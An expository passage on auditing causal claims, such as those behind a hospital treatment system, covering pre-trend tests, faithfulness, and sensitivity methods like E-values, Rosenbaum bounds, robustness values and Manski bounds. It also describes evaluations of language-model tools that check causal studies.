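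A failed negative control also shows roughly how large the bias is. The relative risk of death rose from 0.39 before the season to 0.74 after it, so the bias seems to fade with time. If it faded steadily, bias alone would produce a relative risk of about 0.54 midway, close to the 0.56 found during the season. The 2006 study likewise concluded that bias could account for the whole apparent effect. The vaccine may still prevent deaths. *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* compared weeks of high and low influenza activity among 1.4 million people in Ontario, which would largely cancel out lasting differences in health. It estimated that the vaccine prevented 22% of influenza-associated deaths (confidence interval −6% to 42%).

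The hospital's auditor could look at deaths in the first hour after treatment, before the drug can act. If treated patients die more often in that hour than untreated patients with the same recorded severity, something unrecorded is influencing who gets treated. If the rates are equal, the auditor has ruled out only hidden causes that affect deaths that early, and could still miss one like frailty, which might make little difference in the first hour but a great deal over a month.

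### Trends before a policy

Suppose the hospital group introduces its system at only some of its hospitals. Over the next year, the recovery rate rises by six points at the hospitals with the system and by two at the others, and the developer credits the system with the four-point difference. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the system, both sets of hospitals would have improved equally. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, but researchers can check whether recovery rates at the two sets of hospitals moved in parallel in earlier years.

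*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined how well such checks work. Roth found 70 papers with a plot of this kind in three leading economics journals and could run simulations based on 12 of them. The simulations included a steady difference in trend between the groups, and a study passed if no earlier year differed significantly from the year before the policy.

The tests often missed trends large enough to mislead. In the worst case, a trend that the test would detect half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. In the simplest case, with one year before the policy, one year after it, and equally precise estimates for both, a steady trend is exactly as hard to detect before the policy as after it. A trend that the test misses half the time will therefore produce a significant "effect"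 of a policy that does nothing half the time, instead of the 5% of the time that a 95% confidence interval should allow.

Going ahead only when a test finds no difference in earlier trends can make the bias worse. Suppose the hospitals that adopt the system were already gaining two points a year on the others. Measured against the year just before adoption, the gap should be −2 the year before that and +2 the year after adoption, even if the system has no effect. If, by chance, the adopting hospitals do 1.5 points worse than usual in the year just before adoption, the earlier gap shrinks to −0.5, so the trends look parallel, while the apparent effect of the system grows to 3.5. In Roth's simulations with trends that the test caught half the time, keeping only the results that passed worsened the bias in the average effect in 10 of the 12 studies, by up to 48%.

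These results depend on steady trends and on a small sample of published papers, which may have passed partly because their tests were weak. Roth also shows that requiring studies to pass the test can reduce the average bias in published work if most studies have parallel trends and the test is good at detecting those that don't. None of the 12 papers reported how large a trend its data could rule out. An auditor should ask for that number and for the bias that a slightly smaller trend would cause.

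*In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) argues that researchers should keep testing but choose in advance how large a departure from parallel trends they would accept. If the departures before treatment are below that level, the method assumes that those after treatment are no worse, and widens the confidence interval to allow for them. The interval is valid in large samples even though researchers calculate it only if the data pass the test. In a study of local government reform in Vietnam, the test allowed estimates of the effects on cultural programmes and tap water, but not on agricultural centres, where the trends before the reform differed too much.

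The method corrects the statistical distortion that Roth found, but it still relies on an assumption about what would have happened later, which data from the earlier years cannot verify. Fixing the threshold in advance also helps with a problem that Liao (2020) raises in *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions*. Researchers rarely say what they will do if the data reject an assumption, and will probably look for another one that passes. An auditor can ask the developer to commit to a plan for that case before anyone runs the test.

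### Why more data do not make a pass conclusive

Passing a test of independence supports a missing arrow only if the independence is not a coincidence. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example in which X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes, Y is a measure of disease, and Z is a hidden cause of both:

X = aZ + e₁

Y = bX + cZ + e₂

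All three variables have a variance of 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors. The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, even though smoking has a large effect on disease.

Causal discovery methods, which infer graphs from data, usually exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness. Under this assumption, every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Exact cancellation is very unlikely if the coefficients are unrelated. But faithfulness still allows effects that almost cancel, and the correlation that remains can be very hard to detect. The table shows how many people a standard test at the 5% level would need for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a and b as above.

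| c | Correlation of smoking and disease | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.09 | about 970 |
| −0.79 | 0.009 | about 97,000 |
| −0.799 | 0.0009 | about 9.7 million |

For any one of these models, a large enough sample will reveal the correlation. This is called pointwise consistency. Uniform consistency is a stronger guarantee that one sample size keeps the risk of error low for every model the assumptions allow. Robins and colleagues proved that no test of a causal effect is uniformly consistent under the usual assumptions if there may be hidden common causes, however many other variables researchers record. If the time order of the variables is unknown, the problem can arise even without hidden causes. Randomised experiments are an exception.

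An auditor can therefore trust a failed test more than a passed one. Tests for a simple association between two recorded variables can be uniformly consistent, so a large sample can reliably show that two variables are related when the graph implies they are not. But when a graph with a missing arrow passes the test, no sample size guarantees that the effect it leaves out is small.

Defenders of causal discovery can reply that near-cancellations are rare. Robins and colleagues agree that near-cancellations matter less as data accumulate for someone whose prior beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible models. But someone who starts out almost certain that there are hidden common causes may never reach a conclusion. Cancellations are also more likely when someone aims for them. If doctors give sicker patients just enough treatment to raise their chances of recovery to everyone else's,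 treatment and recovery will be statistically unrelated even though the treatment works.

Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. One of them, strong faithfulness, requires that variables be clearly correlated unless the graph implies independence, which rules out near-cancellations. But Spirtes and Zhang cite evidence that this assumption is often false, especially with many variables. They propose a weaker condition for any three variables that are all joined by arrows. A strong arrow must produce a strong enough correlation, but a weak arrow may produce almost none. If the correlation had to be at least a tenth of the arrow's strength, an effect of 0.72 would produce a correlation of at least 0.072, and data from about 1,500 people would be enough to detect it. Their proof covers linear models with normally distributed errors and no hidden common causes. They acknowledge that it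 is unclear whether their condition is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness. An auditor would therefore still depend on an assumption that is open to doubt, but this one includes a number that an expert can question.

### AI tools that check causal studies

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can speed up the checking of assumptions in long technical reports. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a tool that reviews difference-in-differences studies. For each of eleven topics, including parallel trends and the choice of control group, ARGUS searches the study for evidence and rates the risk as low, medium or high. If it finds no relevant passage, it returns "unknown".

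Nobody knows the true effect of a climate policy, so the researchers wrote a short artificial study and inserted one known flaw at a time, either by deleting the evidence for an assumption or by rewriting a section to describe a faulty method. In an early version, the inserted text contained the phrases that the detector searched for, which produced a meaningless score of 100%. After they removed those phrases, ARGUS found 8 of 11 flaws (73%), while a keyword search found 2. On a larger set of 33 flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of the faulty methods but only 45% of the deletions. When it missed a deletion, it returned "unknown" instead of rating the risk low.

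ARGUS had more difficulty with real papers, answering "unknown" to about 40% of the questions across 26 economics papers. Two people also rated five of these papers. ARGUS answered 33 of the 55 questions about those five and was too severe on 25 of them, usually because it had found a weakly relevant passage and treated the missing evidence as a high risk. When the researchers applied a rule that lowered such ratings to "medium", the number that matched the human ratings rose from 8 to 25. But answering "medium" every time would have matched 26, so the matches are weak evidence of skill. ARGUS also does not check whether a pre-trend test could have detected a serious violation, which is the weakness Roth found. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but they would still need to be checked for false alarms. Claude Opus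 4.8 caught every faulty method in the larger set, but in 18 of 22 cases it also flagged the corresponding topic in the sound version of the study.

An auditor might instead ask a language model to redo the analysis. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 artificial datasets, each with a reference estimate. Seven models produced 426 analyses that ran without an error message, but 15.5% of these failed the check, most because their estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and the rest because they gave no usable estimate.

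In a second experiment, nine models read descriptions of real studies, chose a research design, and wrote code to apply it to matching artificial data. They reproduced both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of runs. When given the reference design and its technical conventions, they did so in 51.5%. In many of the failures the code did not execute, in some cases because of limits on answer length. CausalVerify measures whether a model can reproduce a calculation, so even a perfect score would not show that the assumptions behind the calculation are true.

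Before using such a tool on the hospital's records, an auditor could try it on artificial records with a known treatment effect and a few deliberate faults, such as a doctor who affects recovery directly. The auditor should include some records without faults to see how often the tool raises a false alarm.

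## Calculating how wrong an untestable assumption would have to be

An auditor who cannot test an assumption against the records can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how a conclusion changes if the assumption fails by a stated amount. This won't establish whether the hospital's doctors chose patients by frailty, but it shows how much frailty would have to matter to change the conclusion. People who know the wards can then judge whether that is likely.

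### Cornfield's condition

By the late 1950s, researchers had found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might be harmless, and that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain the whole difference, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

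To see why, suppose that smoking does nothing. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. The risk of cancer is r with the gene and s without it. The risk ratio, which is the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk, is then

(r × p₁ + s × (1 − p₁)) / (r × p₀ + s × (1 − p₀))

In *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, Leppälä (2023) gives a short proof using a rule that Pappus of Alexandria proved. If we add the numerators of two fractions and add their denominators, the resulting fraction lies between the two. Here the fractions are p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The second is less than 1, so the risk ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold risk, a gene carried by 10% of non-smokers would have to be carried by at least 90% of smokers. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, it could not explain that risk, because more than 100% of smokers would have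 to carry it.

An auditor needs only the risk ratio to use this condition. But Cornfield's argument assumes a single hidden cause that people either have or lack, and it addresses only whether that cause could explain the whole association.

### The E-value

Cornfield's condition also understates how strong a hidden cause must be to explain an association. A gene exactly nine times as common among smokers would produce a ninefold risk only if nobody without the gene got lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, therefore combined two measures of the hidden cause's strength. Let a be how many times as common the hidden cause is among the treated as among the untreated, and let b be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome.

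The most misleading case is one in which every treated person has the hidden cause, so that a share 1/a of the untreated have it. If the risk without it is s, the treated have a risk of bs, and the untreated have a risk of s × (b/a + 1 − 1/a). Dividing one by the other gives

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele proved that no hidden cause of these strengths can inflate a risk ratio by more than B. The bound also holds for several causes acting together, causes with many levels, and causes whose effect depends on the treatment. Dividing the observed ratio by B gives the smallest value the true ratio could have. One large study of smoking found a risk ratio of 10.73. A gene with a and b both equal to 10.73 satisfies Cornfield's condition, but B is 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.9.

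The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, is the strength at which a hidden cause could explain everything if a and b were equal. Setting a²/(2a − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives the equation a² − 2RR × a + RR = 0, and its larger solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

| Observed risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
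| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 3.41 |
| 3.9 | 7.26 |

If the risk ratio is below 1, the auditor first takes its inverse. The ratio of 3.9 comes from a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The investigators had adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among the mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and formula would still multiply the risk by at least 2.4. VanderWeele and Ding also calculate an E-value of 3.0 for the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 1.8 to 8.7. A hidden cause that strong could make the result compatible with no effect.

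A result can be statistically convincing and still have a low E-value. In VanderWeele and Ding's examples, the link between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia has a smaller p-value than the link with less ovarian cancer in mothers, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4. The leukaemia association is therefore better established, but there is more doubt about whether breastfeeding causes the lower risk.

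The hospital's recovery rates of 68% and 32% give a risk ratio of 2.125 and an E-value of 3.67. In model B, a robust constitution accounts for the whole difference. It is four times as common among treated patients and makes recovery four times as likely. Both ratios exceed 3.67 because only 80% of treated patients have the trait, whereas a trait with both ratios at 3.67 could account for the whole difference only if every treated patient had it.

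When someone proposes a particular hidden cause, the auditor should calculate B instead of comparing each strength with the E-value. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of a risk ratio of 3, which has an E-value of 5.45. A hidden cause with strengths of 5.5 and 3.1 could not fully account for that ratio, because its B is only 2.24, even though one of its strengths exceeds the E-value. The E-value cannot establish whether any cause that strong is plausible.

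### When the size of the effect matters

An estimated effect may shrink enough to change a decision well before it disappears. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026) presents software for many of these calculations and analyses 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. After adjustment for recorded differences, the catheter was associated with 6.3 more deaths within 30 days per 100 patients. Hait asks how strongly a hidden factor would have to affect death to reduce this difference to two per 100, an illustrative threshold, or to zero. The table gives these strengths as odds ratios. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the odds ratio is the odds for patients with the factor divided by the odds for patients without it.

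| Share with the hidden factor: catheter / no catheter | Odds ratio that leaves 2 deaths per 100 | Odds ratio that leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 14 | about 700 |
| 40% / 20% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% / 20% | 2.3 | 3.4 |

A factor too weak to account for all the extra deaths could still account for enough of them that the rest would not matter for treatment. The table also shows how much the result depends on the difference in how common the factor is between the groups, which the E-value does not include. The table's calculation needs a fitted model and the patients' recorded characteristics, not just a published ratio.

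An extra fact about a hidden cause can reverse the conclusion about whether it could explain a finding. Leppälä considers the finding that breastfed children are less likely to develop type 2 diabetes, with an odds ratio of 0.61. Mothers' own diabetes might explain this, because it raises the child's odds 3.4 times. To do so, it would have to be only about 1.35 times as common among mothers who never breastfed as among those who did, and a review had found a ratio of 1.36. But if fewer than 30% of mothers who breastfed have diabetes, that 1.36 corresponds to an odds ratio of at most 1.63, and the explanation requires an odds ratio of at least 5.7.

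### Rosenbaum's bound

Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 method applies to studies that pair each treated patient with an untreated one who looks the same in the records. If the records capture everything relevant, both members of the pair were equally likely to be treated. Rosenbaum lets their odds of treatment differ by a factor of up to Γ (gamma) because of something unrecorded. *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) describes the aim as finding how far a study must depart from a randomised experiment before its results become uninformative.

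Suppose the hospital's auditor finds 100 pairs in which exactly one patient recovered, and in 82 of them that patient was the treated one. If the treatment did nothing, the same patient in each pair would have recovered anyway. The probability that this patient was the treated one is one half with no hidden bias, and at most Γ/(1 + Γ) with a bias of up to Γ. The worst-case p-value is the probability that the treated patient is the one who recovered in 82 or more of the 100 pairs, if the probability in each pair is Γ/(1 + Γ).

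| Γ | Highest probability that the patient who recovers is the treated one | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | below 0.000001 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.06 |
| 4.5 | 82% | 0.54 |

The worst-case p-value passes 0.05 when Γ is about 2.9. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this threshold the sensitivity value. Random pairing would produce the figure of 82 in 100 from recovery rates of 68% and 32%. With more pairs, the sensitivity value would rise towards 4.5 but never pass it, because a bias that large would produce the 82% by itself.

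Published results are often much more fragile. *Evaluating the Effect of Appropriate Complementary Feeding Practices on Child Growth*, a study of children in Malawi, found that the apparent benefit of suitable foods for stunting came into question when Γ was between 1.1 and 1.2. For wasting, this happened when Γ was between 1.7 and 1.8.

Rosenbaum's bound is a worst case, because it assumes that the hidden factor perfectly predicts which patients would recover. In model B, the robust patients' odds of treatment are 16 times those of the others, far more than 4.5, because the trait predicts recovery only imperfectly. The bound also has to cover the most biased pair. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out that a single patient who was certain to get the treatment makes the true Γ infinite, and so it examines using an average bias across pairs instead.

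### The robustness value

Many studies estimate effects by linear regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the treatment and other recorded variables. For these, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed the robustness value in 2020. It measures a hidden cause by how much variation it explains. Write D for the share it explains of the variation in treatment that the recorded variables leave over, and Y for the share it explains of the variation in outcome that the treatment and the recorded variables leave over. The bias, as a fraction of the estimated effect, is at most

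√(Y × D / (1 − D)) / f, where f = |t| / √df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. The robustness value RV is the common value of D and Y at which the bias equals the whole estimate. That requires RV/√(1 − RV) = f, which gives

RV = (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) / 2

Cinelli and Hazlett's example concerns Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and a militia attacked civilians in 2003 and 2004. Hazlett had studied whether people injured in the attacks became more or less willing to make peace. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) describes a version of the data that covers 1,276 villagers and scores their attitudes from 0 to 1. Injured people were more favourable to peace, with t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom. Dividing t by the square root of the degrees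 of freedom gives f = 4.18/27.98 = 0.149, so f² is 0.0223 and RV is 0.139.

A hidden cause that explained 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes could account for the entire result. If it explained less than 13.9% of one, it would have to explain more than 13.9% of the other. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) also describes the extreme case, in which the hidden cause explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. It would then have to explain only f²/(1 + f²) of the variation in treatment, which is 2.2% for Darfur. Explaining 7.6% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

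The word "remaining" matters in these statements because the regression already adjusts for village and gender, according to *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025). It therefore compares people of the same gender from the same village. A critic who proposes a hidden cause has to name something that differs between these neighbours, such as their political activity. The adjustment for village already covers the possibility that some villages were both more peaceable and more exposed. An auditor can calculate RV from two numbers in an ordinary results table, but needs the list of adjustments to interpret it.

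For the hospital's figures of 68% and 32%, f is 0.386 and the RV is 32%. The trait in model B explains 36% of the variation in treatment, which is above the RV, and 26% of the remaining variation in recovery, which is below it. Together they are exactly enough to remove the effect.

### Bounds with no assumption about hidden causes

The calculations so far require someone to judge the strength of a hidden cause. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) observes that this is difficult if nobody has a particular cause in mind or if there may be many. An auditor can instead follow Manski's advice to begin with the weakest assumptions, by first working out what follows from the records alone.

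Of every 1,000 patients in the hospital's records, 500 received the treatment and 340 of them recovered. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have recovered with it, so if everyone had received it, the total would have been between 340 and 840. Of the 500 untreated patients, 160 recovered. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 treated patients could have recovered without treatment, so if no one had received it, the total would have been between 160 and 660. The effect of the treatment is therefore between 340 − 660 = −320 and 840 − 160 = 680 recoveries per 1,000 patients, or between −32 and 68 percentage points.

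For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many records there are. The range shows how much of the developer's 36-point figure comes from assumptions. Each later row of the table adds one assumption to the records.

| Added assumption | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −32 to 68 |
| The treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 to 68 |
| Treated patients had no better prospects than untreated ones | 36 to 68 |
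| Treated patients had no worse prospects than untreated ones | −32 to 36 |

"Prospects" means the chance of recovery under the same treatment. If doctors treated the sickest patients first, the 68% recovery rate among the treated understates how many of the untreated would have recovered with treatment, and the 32% rate among the untreated overstates how many of the treated would have recovered without it. The true effect is then at least 36 points. If doctors avoided treating frail patients, the true effect is at most 36 points and may be zero. An auditor can therefore learn a lot by asking doctors whether they favored sicker or healthier patients, even if the doctors cannot say how strongly.

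*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) attributes a formula for similar bounds on risk ratios to Arvid Sjölander. The hospital's true risk ratio lies between 0.52 and 5.25 by that formula.

### A general method

Most of these methods deal with hidden common causes. An auditor may instead doubt an exclusion restriction, or the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone. Until recently, each of these doubts required its own mathematical method. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, November 2026) describes a procedure that covers all three kinds of assumption and many study designs.

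The procedure sorts patients by how they would respond. With one treatment and one outcome, there are four types: those who recover with or without treatment, those who do not recover in either case, those whom the treatment saves and those whom it harms. Nobody knows the share of each type, but the records limit which combinations are possible. An assumption such as "no harm" sets one share to zero. Duarte relaxes it by allowing that share to be anything up to a limit θ (theta), and a computer searches for the smallest and largest effects that still fit the records. Allowing the treatment to harm up to 5% of patients lowers the bottom of the hospital's range from 0 to −5 points and leaves the top at 68.

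To relax the assumption of no hidden common cause, Duarte divides the population into a part where it holds and a part, making up at most a share θ, where it may fail in any way. The smallest θ at which the sign of the effect becomes uncertain is also called a robustness value, but it is a share of the population, not of variation. For the hospital it is about 26%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 340 did not recover. Suppose 265 of those would not have recovered with the treatment either. Among the other 235 untreated patients, 160 recovered, which is 68%, the same as among the treated. The treatment would then appear to help only because the doctors had left those 265 patients untreated.

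Duarte also reanalyses a study of whether voting is a habit. In an experiment, some Americans received a message saying their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. The message raised turnout, and researchers used it as an instrument to estimate how voting once affects voting later. Among people whom the message persuaded to vote, voting once appeared to raise the chance of voting in a later election by 12.8 percentage points. With data on 221,642 people, the estimate has a 95% lower limit of 10.0 points, so the result looks secure.

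The estimated effect of voting in one election on voting in a later one depends on two untestable assumptions. The message must not have annoyed anyone into staying home, and it must have affected turnout in the later election only through the earlier vote. If either assumption may fail for just 1.06% of people, the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. The threshold is so low because the message persuaded only about 8% of its recipients to vote, so a 12.8-point effect among them amounts to roughly one extra later vote per 100 people. If one person in 100 voted later because they remembered the message, that would account for the whole effect without any habit.

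A second reanalysis concerns the claim that a university degree made British voters about 10 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union. Without assumptions about hidden causes, the effect could be anywhere from −56.8 to 43.2 points. The claim that degrees reduced support holds if unrestricted confounding affects no more than 6.5% of the population.

Duarte's software, autobounds, can set up and solve such problems from a description of the model. It works with variables that take a limited number of values, so an auditor would have to divide age or blood pressure into bands. The bounds are exact only if the computer finds the true minimum and maximum.

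*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) describes a related calculation for economic models with random terms. Andrews and colleagues' example of shoppers' choices assumed a particular distribution for the random term ε. Christensen and Connault keep the rest of such a model fixed, let the distribution of ε move up to a stated distance from the assumed one, and find the lowest and highest predictions that result. An outsider would need the model's full set of equations to do this.

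### What the auditor has to be given

| Calculation | What the auditor needs | Result for the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Cornfield's condition | The risk ratio | The hidden cause is at least 2.1 times as common among the treated |
| E-value | The risk ratio and its confidence limits | 3.7 |
| Rosenbaum's bound | Outcomes of matched pairs | Γ of up to 4.5 |
| Robustness value | t and the degrees of freedom | 32% |
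| Manski's bounds | The recovery rates and the share treated | −32 to 68 points |
| Duarte's method | The causal graph and the frequency of every combination of values | 26% of patients |

These thresholds measure different things, and Hait's software deliberately does not rank them. If a developer reported only that the treatment raises recovery by 36 points, the auditor could not calculate most of them. A 36-point difference gives an E-value of 3.7 if the recovery rates are 68% and 32%, but 19.5 if they are 40% and 4%. Behavioural testing would not supply the missing figures, because it produces recommendations, not recovery rates or standard errors.

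The list of adjustments matters as much as the numbers. VanderWeele and Ding imagine two studies of breastfeeding that both have an E-value of 2.5. The first adjusted for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, and the second only for whether the mother went to college. The same E-value is stronger evidence of an effect in the first study, because a hidden cause would have to act independently of all five measures to undermine it. If the hospital's developer had already adjusted for frailty, a doctor's objection about frailty would no longer apply, but the auditor would need the list to know that.

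A developer who published only one threshold would also choose the method behind it, which raises the same problem as Tamer's ranges. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026), the method economists use most fails two basic tests that Cinelli and Hazlett's method passes, and the data cannot show which method is appropriate. An auditor who has the underlying statistics can try several methods.

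## Judging how large a violation is plausible

A threshold such as the hospital's E-value of 3.7 is useful only if someone can judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. An auditor can compare such a cause with the variables the hospital recorded, ask people who know the wards, or check how far similar estimates were from the results of later experiments.

### Comparison with recorded variables

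Developers can defend a result by arguing that no hidden cause is likely to matter more than a strong recorded one, such as age. Suppose being under 70 is twice as common among the hospital's treated patients as among the untreated, and multiplies the chance of recovery by 1.5. Ding and VanderWeele's bound implies that a hidden cause with the same strengths could multiply the risk ratio by at most 2 × 1.5 / (2 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.2. The hospital's ratio of 2.125 would fall no lower than 1.77, so the treatment would still help.

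*Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* makes such a comparison for patients who take a common type of painkiller along with a drug against blood clots. For bleeding in the stomach or gut, the E-value was 5.45, or 2.64 for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. The strongest recorded risk factor, a peptic ulcer, multiplied the risk of bleeding by 2.80. A hidden cause that raised the risk no more than an ulcer does could not explain the whole association, however much more common it was among patients who took the painkiller, because the bias cannot exceed the strength of the cause's link to either the painkiller or bleeding. But it could make the result compatible with no effect if it were about 2.5 times as common among those patients. Ulcers probably do not follow this pattern, since doctors try not to give these painkillers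 to people who have them. An auditor therefore needs to know how a benchmark variable relates to the treatment as well as to the outcome.

Several researchers want such comparisons to become routine. *Contextualizing E-values for Interpretable Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding Analyses* (2020) proposes an "Observed Covariate E-value", which relates the threshold to the variables a study recorded. The GRADE Working Group, which issues guidelines for rating medical evidence, has suggested comparing the E-value of a pooled result with a measured "reference confounder", according to *How to report E-values for meta-analyses*.

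The comparison can mislead because the recorded variables may not include the important ones. A hospital records age because it is easy to record, but frailty, which is harder to record, may influence doctors more. Several hidden causes together can also be stronger than any single benchmark. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) also point out, in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, that a variable's association with the outcome depends on which other variables the analysis adjusts for, and differs between populations. In the hospital, age will look weaker after adjustment for severity, because older patients tend to be more severely ill. "No stronger than age" then describes a weaker hidden cause, so the result looks safer even though the patients are the same.

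### What a ratio of one should mean

Economists often compare the hidden variables with all the recorded ones together. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, wrote that hidden differences between people would have to matter at least three times as much as the recorded ones to account for their whole estimate of the slave trade's effect on trust. Researchers commonly call a result robust if this ratio is above 1, meaning that the hidden variables would have to matter more than the recorded ones to overturn it.

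Diegert and colleagues list eleven ways of defining such a ratio and propose two requirements for choosing among them. They imagine a complete list of the variables that someone could have recorded, and a random draw that decides which ones the researcher sees. The first requirement, consistency, is that the ratio should be close to 1 when the list is long and the researcher sees half of it, because the recorded and hidden variables are then equally important on average. The second, monotonicity, is that the ratio should rise above 1 when the researcher sees less than half and fall below 1 when the researcher sees more.

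One measure that meets both requirements uses a regression to predict the treatment from every variable on the list. It divides the standard deviation of the hidden variables' part of the prediction by that of the recorded variables' part. If the variables are uncorrelated and there are h hidden ones for each recorded one, the ratio approaches √h as the list grows, so it approaches 2 when h is 4.

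The most widely used measure, which Emily Oster published in 2019, meets neither requirement. It first removes from the hidden variables whatever the recorded ones can predict, but does not do the reverse. When the two sets are correlated, this one-sided step can move the ratio to any value, even if the researcher has recorded exactly half of the variables.

Diegert and colleagues checked that this happens with real data. They took 22 variables from a study of how American frontier history relates to Republican voting, treated them as the complete list, and hid some of them in every possible combination. The table shows how often the hidden variables came out as no more important than the recorded ones under each measure.

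| Variables the researcher sees | Diegert and colleagues' measure | Cinelli and Hazlett's measure | Oster's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 22 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 28.7% |
| 11 of 22 | 50.0% | 51.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 of 22 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

By Oster's measure, even three hidden variables came out as more important than the other 19 in 71% of the combinations. The measure's median should have risen as the number of hidden variables rose from 3 to 19, but it fell from 1.77 to 1.02. Diegert and colleagues found 12 papers from 2024 and 2025 in the top five economics journals that calculated this measure. They recommend Cinelli and Hazlett's method, their own, or any other that meets both requirements, and doubt that any theory will single out one best method.

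These requirements define what a ratio of 1 means, but they don't establish whether the hidden variables in a particular study matter less than the recorded ones. Diegert and colleagues do not believe that researchers record variables at random. If the hospital's developer asked doctors what they consider and recorded their main reasons, the hidden variables probably matter less than a random draw would imply. If the developer used whatever the billing system stored, the hidden variables may matter more. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer chose the variables.

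### Expert judgement and the dispute over E-values

Experts can judge a threshold using their knowledge of the subject. Few known factors double the risk of death from all causes, but several multiply the risk of suicide by five or ten. An E-value of 2 is therefore stronger evidence in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide.

Critics doubt that the E-value helps with this judgement. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019), John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum objected that it rises almost linearly with the estimated effect and so adds no information. They are right about the arithmetic, since for any risk ratio of 2 or more, subtracting 0.5 from twice the ratio gives the E-value to within 0.1. They also argued that no general rule can determine when an E-value is small enough to cause concern.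 Even a large E-value may not be reassuring, because dozens of weak hidden causes could together explain the result.

Sander Greenland made nearly the opposite complaint in 2020, that a low E-value can make a study look worse than it is. Hidden causes are often linked to variables such as age and sex, and adjusting for these variables removes much of the bias. Richard MacLehose, Greenland and others added in 2021 that epidemiology has few cases in which a previously unsuspected hidden cause completely refuted a plausible association.

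VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding answered the first criticism in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019), and VanderWeele and Mathur returned to the subject the next year. They agree that the E-value needs context and say they never proposed a cut-off. They want researchers to report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence interval, name the hidden causes they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the known strength of those causes. They think the method is most useful when one known cause is unrecorded, or when the study has adjusted for every known cause and only an unknown one might remain. If three or four important causes are known but unrecorded, they think researchers probably need different data.

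Authors rarely used E-values this way in the method's first years. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found that 87 papers had reported 516 E-values by the end of 2018.

| Authors' view of hidden confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
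| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

E-values were slightly lower in papers that reported little concern about confounding than in papers that reported concern, so they can hardly have determined the verdicts. Only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with how strong hidden confounders would be expected to be in their field, and only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

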